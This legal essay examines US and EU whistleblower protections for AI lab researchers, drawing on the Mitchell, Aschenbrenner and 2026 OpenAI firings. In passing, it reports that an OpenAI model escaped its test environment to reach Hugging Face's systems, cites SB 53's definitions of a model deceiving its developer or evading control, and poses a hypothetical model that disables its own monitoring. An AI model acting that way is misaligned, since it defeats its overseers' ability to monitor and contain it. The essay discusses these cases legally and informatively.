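The public evidence that Google had a motive to retaliate is stronger than the evidence that it fired Mitchell because of that motive. Google would probably have investigated any employee after an automatic alert about thousands of files. Retaliation could most easily have affected the choice between dismissal and a lighter penalty, and almost nothing is known about how Google made that choice. On this evidence, Mitchell would have struggled to meet the federal test. She would have had a better chance under the California statute, because once she had shown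 that her complaints contributed to the firing, Google would have had to prove that it would have fired an uncritical employee for the same conduct.

### The 2019 firings

Google had cited data security in earlier firings of critics. On 25 November 2019 it dismissed the software engineers Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Fortune (2019) reported that Google told staff the engineers had committed "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies by opening documents outside the scope of their jobs. The engineers denied this and said Google had fired them for organising against its work with US Customs and Border Protection.

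According to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*, Duke, Rivers and Waldman had found signs in internal documents that Google intended to work with the border agency. Google also fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up message telling colleagues they had the right to organise.

In 2020 a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, issued a complaint, which is a formal accusation rather than a ruling, covering two of the five firings. The director alleged that Google had retaliated against Berland for opening documents and calendars that it had made available to staff (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). Google answered that it had punished people "who abused their privileged access to internal systems".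 Berland later testified that he had followed changes to colleagues' calendars to find out whether an anti-union consulting firm was involved in censoring internal criticism. He said he had told Google's investigators that he was worried about employees' rights.

The board at first dismissed the claims of the other three engineers, then revived them after President Biden replaced its general counsel. Berland settled privately, and the board approved the deal in July 2021. The remaining cases went to trial that August. The judge ordered Google to hand over documents about its work with the consulting firm on Project Vivian. According to the judge, Google's director of employment law had described the campaign as a way to convince employees "that unions suck".

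Google settled before the judge could rule on the firings. According to CNN's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* (2022), the March 2022 agreement covered the four remaining engineers and two other employees whom Google had allegedly questioned coercively and disciplined unlawfully. None of the four got their jobs back, and the documents stayed secret. Three of the engineers had also sued in California, arguing that Google had broken the "Don't Be Evil" line in its code of conduct, but they withdrew the suit.

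Google could use the 2019 firings to argue that it enforces its data rules strictly. It had dismissed engineers for opening documents inside the company, whereas Mitchell allegedly sent files outside it. Most security teams would consider that worse. On this view, she would have lost her job even if she had never criticised anyone. But the argument only works if the 2019 firings were lawful, and the settlements left that undecided.

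Duke said that his case depended on whether Google enforced the policy arbitrarily or against people who were organising. Mitchell's case depends on the same question. All six people were critics, which fits a pattern of retaliation, but journalists are much more likely to report the firing of an activist than of an unknown engineer who copied some files, so these cases cannot show how often Google punishes employees who aren't critics. Project Vivian is evidence of hostility to unions, but it does not show that Google fired Mitchell for complaining about discrimination.

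Google's public comment about Mitchell was less of a departure than the union claimed, at least where activists were concerned. Eidelson reports that in 2019 Google published a blog post under the name of its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, telling employees that it had put people on leave for sharing confidential documents and tracking colleagues' calendars.

### Managers and federal labour law

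Unlike the engineers, Mitchell probably could not have relied on the National Labor Relations Act. The Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it has excluded supervisors since 1947. It defines a supervisor as someone who uses independent judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline or direct other workers, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight.

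Google's statement on the firing referred to "this manager's conduct", Axios reported. Whether someone is legally a supervisor depends on her authority, not her title. But Mitchell was running the Ethical AI team when Google locked her account, so she would probably count as one. Joining the Alphabet Workers Union would not have changed that. Title VII and section 1102.5 do not exclude supervisors, which is another reason a claim about discrimination would have suited her better than one about organising.

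### Curley v. Google

April Curley, a Google recruiter who worked with historically Black colleges, said in December 2020 that the company had fired her for raising concerns about its commitment to diversity. An organisation that connects students at those colleges with employers then cancelled an agreement with Google, according to Bloomberg (2021). Pichai's meeting with college leaders, which Mitchell tweeted about, followed in January.

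Curley sued in 2022, and other former employees joined her. They alleged that Google steered Black workers into lower-level jobs, paid them less, and subjected them to a hostile environment if they spoke out. The case became a class action. Google agreed to settle for $50 million, and the federal court in Northern California gave final approval in May 2026, according to Ben Crump Law (2026), whose founder represented the plaintiffs. Newsday reports that Google also committed to analyze pay equity and to limit forced private arbitration of employee disputes through at least August 2026.

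Google denied treating anyone improperly, and the settlement is not an admission of liability. Neither Mitchell nor Gebru was among the named plaintiffs. The court approved the settlement as fair to the Black employees it covered but did not rule on why Mitchell or Gebru left Google.

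## What protects a researcher who raises concerns inside an AI lab

Mitchell complained that Google discriminated against women and Black employees, and she warned that its new review of papers could lead to censorship. Safety researchers at AI labs now also worry that the systems they build could cause mass deaths or escape control. US law protects complaints about discrimination fairly well, complaints about danger only in part, and complaints about suppressed research barely at all. It also gives much stronger protection to making a complaint than to copying documents to prove it.

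The table shows the position in December 2026 for someone who works in California.

| Concern | Main law | The complaint | Copying the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | Title VII, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Protected | Protected only if a court finds it reasonable |
| Suppressed research | None specific | Protected only if the suppression breaks another law | No specific protection |
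| Danger from AI systems | SB 53, section 1102.5 | Protected if it goes to the government or the right people in the company | SB 53 does not mention it |

### Suppressed research

No general US law gives a company's researchers the right to publish their work. Google could lawfully have ordered the withdrawal of the Stochastic Parrots paper for a poor reason, or simply because it disliked the conclusions. An employee who objects to such an order has to connect it to a breach of some law. For example, if a listed company suppressed findings that contradicted what it was telling investors, she might rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

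California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives researchers another possible ground for complaint. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company blocked a paper on a catastrophic risk while publicly denying that the risk existed, a researcher there could therefore report the denial as a violation and cite the blocked paper as evidence.

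SB 53 would not have helped with the Stochastic Parrots paper, which was about energy use and bias. The law lets companies publish their risk summaries in a model card, the format Mitchell's team devised, but does not require them to report on bias.

### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 gives its strongest protections to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone who tests models for that behaviour should qualify, but someone with Mitchell's job at Google probably would not, because her team worked mainly on bias and on documenting how models perform.

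A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things the Act lists:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
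- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise this threshold as too high. It does exclude many serious harms. A product could harm many children one at a time without causing a catastrophe as the Act defines it. They write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

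But they overstate the problem when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the threshold. A covered employee can also report that the company has violated the Act's transparency rules, however small the danger. If a large developer commits to a test in its published framework and then skips it, she can report that without having to claim that 50 people could die.

SB 53 protects a researcher only if she has reasonable cause for her concern and reports it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, outside safety organisations or former colleagues.

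If the company punishes her, the burden of proof favours her in the same way as under section 1102.6. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order cannot stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

Employees outside the definition keep their ordinary rights under section 1102.5, including the right to report violations of SB 53. A researcher in Mitchell's old job who learned that Google had published a false statement about catastrophic risk could report it to the attorney general. She would have less protection if she reported a danger that didn't involve a violation of the law.

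None of these provisions mentions copying. A company cannot use a confidentiality rule to stop a covered employee from giving the attorney general qualifying information, which probably includes relevant documents. But it might still be able to punish her for first sending a document to her personal email.

### Trade secrets

A federal statute, 18 USC 1833(b), gives some protection to a researcher who hands over a document. She is not liable under civil or criminal trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. If she sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

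The immunity is a defence to a trade-secret claim, but it does not give a researcher a right to keep her job or excuse unlawful access to the material. It also depends on a suspected violation of law, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but legal cannot safely rely on it.

For someone in Mitchell's position, protection would again depend on who received the documents. If she had sent confidential documents about discrimination to a lawyer, she would have had a good argument for immunity from a trade-secret claim. Transferring files to her own Google Drive is not a disclosure to a lawyer or an official, even if she meant to show them to one later.

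### Proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let an AI employee report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without having to identify a violation. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee responsible for labour.

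They illustrate the gap with an incident from 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell now works. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the federal government, it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected her. SB 53 might not have, because a break-in at another company does not necessarily threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property. Grassley's bill would make her case much easier, because she would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

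The bill also responds to the contracts that AI companies have asked departing employees to sign. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argues that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government, and reports that 22 groups back the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 already stops developers from using contracts to block protected reports by covered employees, but it does not give former employees a general right to criticise the company in public.

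In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but in August it was still only a proposal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor.

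Congress could also weaken the protection Californians already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. Federal law overrides SB 53 where they conflict, so whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions survived would depend on the wording of any such bill.

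### The European rules

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers who report inside the company or to a public authority. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. If an employer punishes a worker after a protected report, it must prove that it had another reason.

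The directive gives workers who gather evidence more protection than American law does. A worker who had reasonable grounds to believe her report is not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime. A researcher in Paris who copied a safety assessment from a folder she was entitled to open would therefore be better protected than a colleague who did the same in California. The directive would not have helped Mitchell, who worked in the United States and was reportedly collecting evidence of discrimination at work rather than a breach of the AI Act. Google DeepMind's London headquarters is also outside the EU, so its researchers there depend on British law.

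### The labs' internal channels

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough that SB 53 requires them to have an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation, which is an easier test than the reasonable cause required for protection against retaliation. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those she has accused.

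In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nonetheless credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. But a company can run the channel with its own staff, and although it must explain employees' rights to them, it need not publish its procedure. SB 53 also does not require a company to say which documents an employee may attach or keep. Rules of that kind were central to Mitchell's case and to two later disputes at OpenAI.

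### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Press reports at the time said the company suspected him of leaking information. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI #8* that the fullest account of what Aschenbrenner shared is his own.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need. He said he had checked it for sensitive details and then sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the company. By his account, when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

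He also said OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo that criticised its security. He claimed the company told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

If Aschenbrenner's account of that conversation is accurate, it is the kind of evidence Mitchell lacks, because it would show that an internal complaint affected the choice between a warning and dismissal. That could be enough under California law, but he would first have to show that the law protected the memo. SB 53 did not yet exist, but under it he would have to connect the weak security to a catastrophic risk or show that OpenAI was breaking the security promises in its own framework.

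The document he shared is harder to defend legally than Mitchell's notes, even if it was less sensitive. He sent it out for comments, not to preserve evidence of wrongdoing, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside researchers. But he has said what he sent and roughly who received it, while Mitchell has publicly disclosed neither.

### OpenAI's firings in October 2026

Two and a half years later OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in a similar dispute. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The firings became public on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and later told Fortune, without giving details, that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team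 members*).

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that the company was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI says that the policies were clear and that a thorough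 investigation found violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

Wang's case bears more directly on what an employee may read. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it within minutes. If this is accurate, she looks far more careful than O'Day, who searched his supervisor's desk, but OpenAI has not given its version.

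Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was more cautious. He said California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company but not to private third parties or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

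Bullock's reading fits the text of SB 53, but the result is awkward. The Act requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, yet it gives no specific protection to an employee who speaks candidly to one of those assessors. A general right to send confidential files to any safety group would go too far, since a group might have poor security or ties to a competitor. A narrower right to answer questions from an auditor the company appointed would avoid most of that risk. It might have protected Korbak, depending on what he told METR. Nolan reports that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to guard.

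Like Google in Mitchell's case, OpenAI described the breach in general terms and did not share its evidence. The three also say that colleagues were discussing an allegation OpenAI had never put to them, about a board-level memo. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI show that it had enforced an existing rule and not invented one for people it wanted to remove.

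### Keeping a record without taking the files

Suppose a safety researcher at a large California lab runs a test in which a new model switches off its own monitoring. The company releases the model with a risk summary that reports no such behaviour. She suspects the summary is misleading, which would violate SB 53, and she worries that someone will delete the results.

A researcher should talk to an employment lawyer before copying anything. The lawyer can tell her whether SB 53 covers her and whether she needs any documents at all. She may not, because the Act requires only that she have reasonable cause for her belief. Legal advice costs money, and it takes time while the model is already in use. Under SB 53, a court can order the company to pay her legal fees, but only if she sues and wins.

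A researcher who raises concerns can write a dated note of what she did and whom she told, leaving out test data, code and anything else confidential. "On 3 March I told my manager that the summary omitted a test result" would be enough. This follows the Sixth Circuit's advice to Niswander, and such a note is much safer to keep at home than confidential documents. It is weaker evidence than the test results, because the company can say that she misunderstood them.

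She can also list where the relevant records are, their dates, and who holds them. Her lawyer could use the list to request the right documents in a lawsuit, and the attorney general could use it in an investigation. File names can reveal secrets, so she should ask the lawyer what the list may contain and who should hold it. The list cannot replace a file that the company has deleted, however.

She then has to decide where to report. The internal channel could get the summary corrected quickly, and she can use it anonymously, but if only four people saw the test, her managers may guess who complained. She could instead use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, but that is likely to be slower and would give her less influence over what happened next. SB 53 exempts her report to the hotline from public-records requests, although the attorney general can share it with other parts of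 government.

If a researcher expects a lawsuit, her lawyer can write to the company demanding that it preserve the test results and related messages. A company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks penalties in court. But the letter will usually identify her and turn a disagreement at work into a legal dispute, so she could lose the anonymity of the internal channel by sending it too early.

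Even if she does all this, the company could still fire her. She could then ask for a temporary order under SB 53, and the company would have to justify the dismissal without pointing to a folder of copied files. If she had downloaded the whole test archive to be safe, the company would have a legitimate reason to fire her, and she might lose a case she would otherwise have won.
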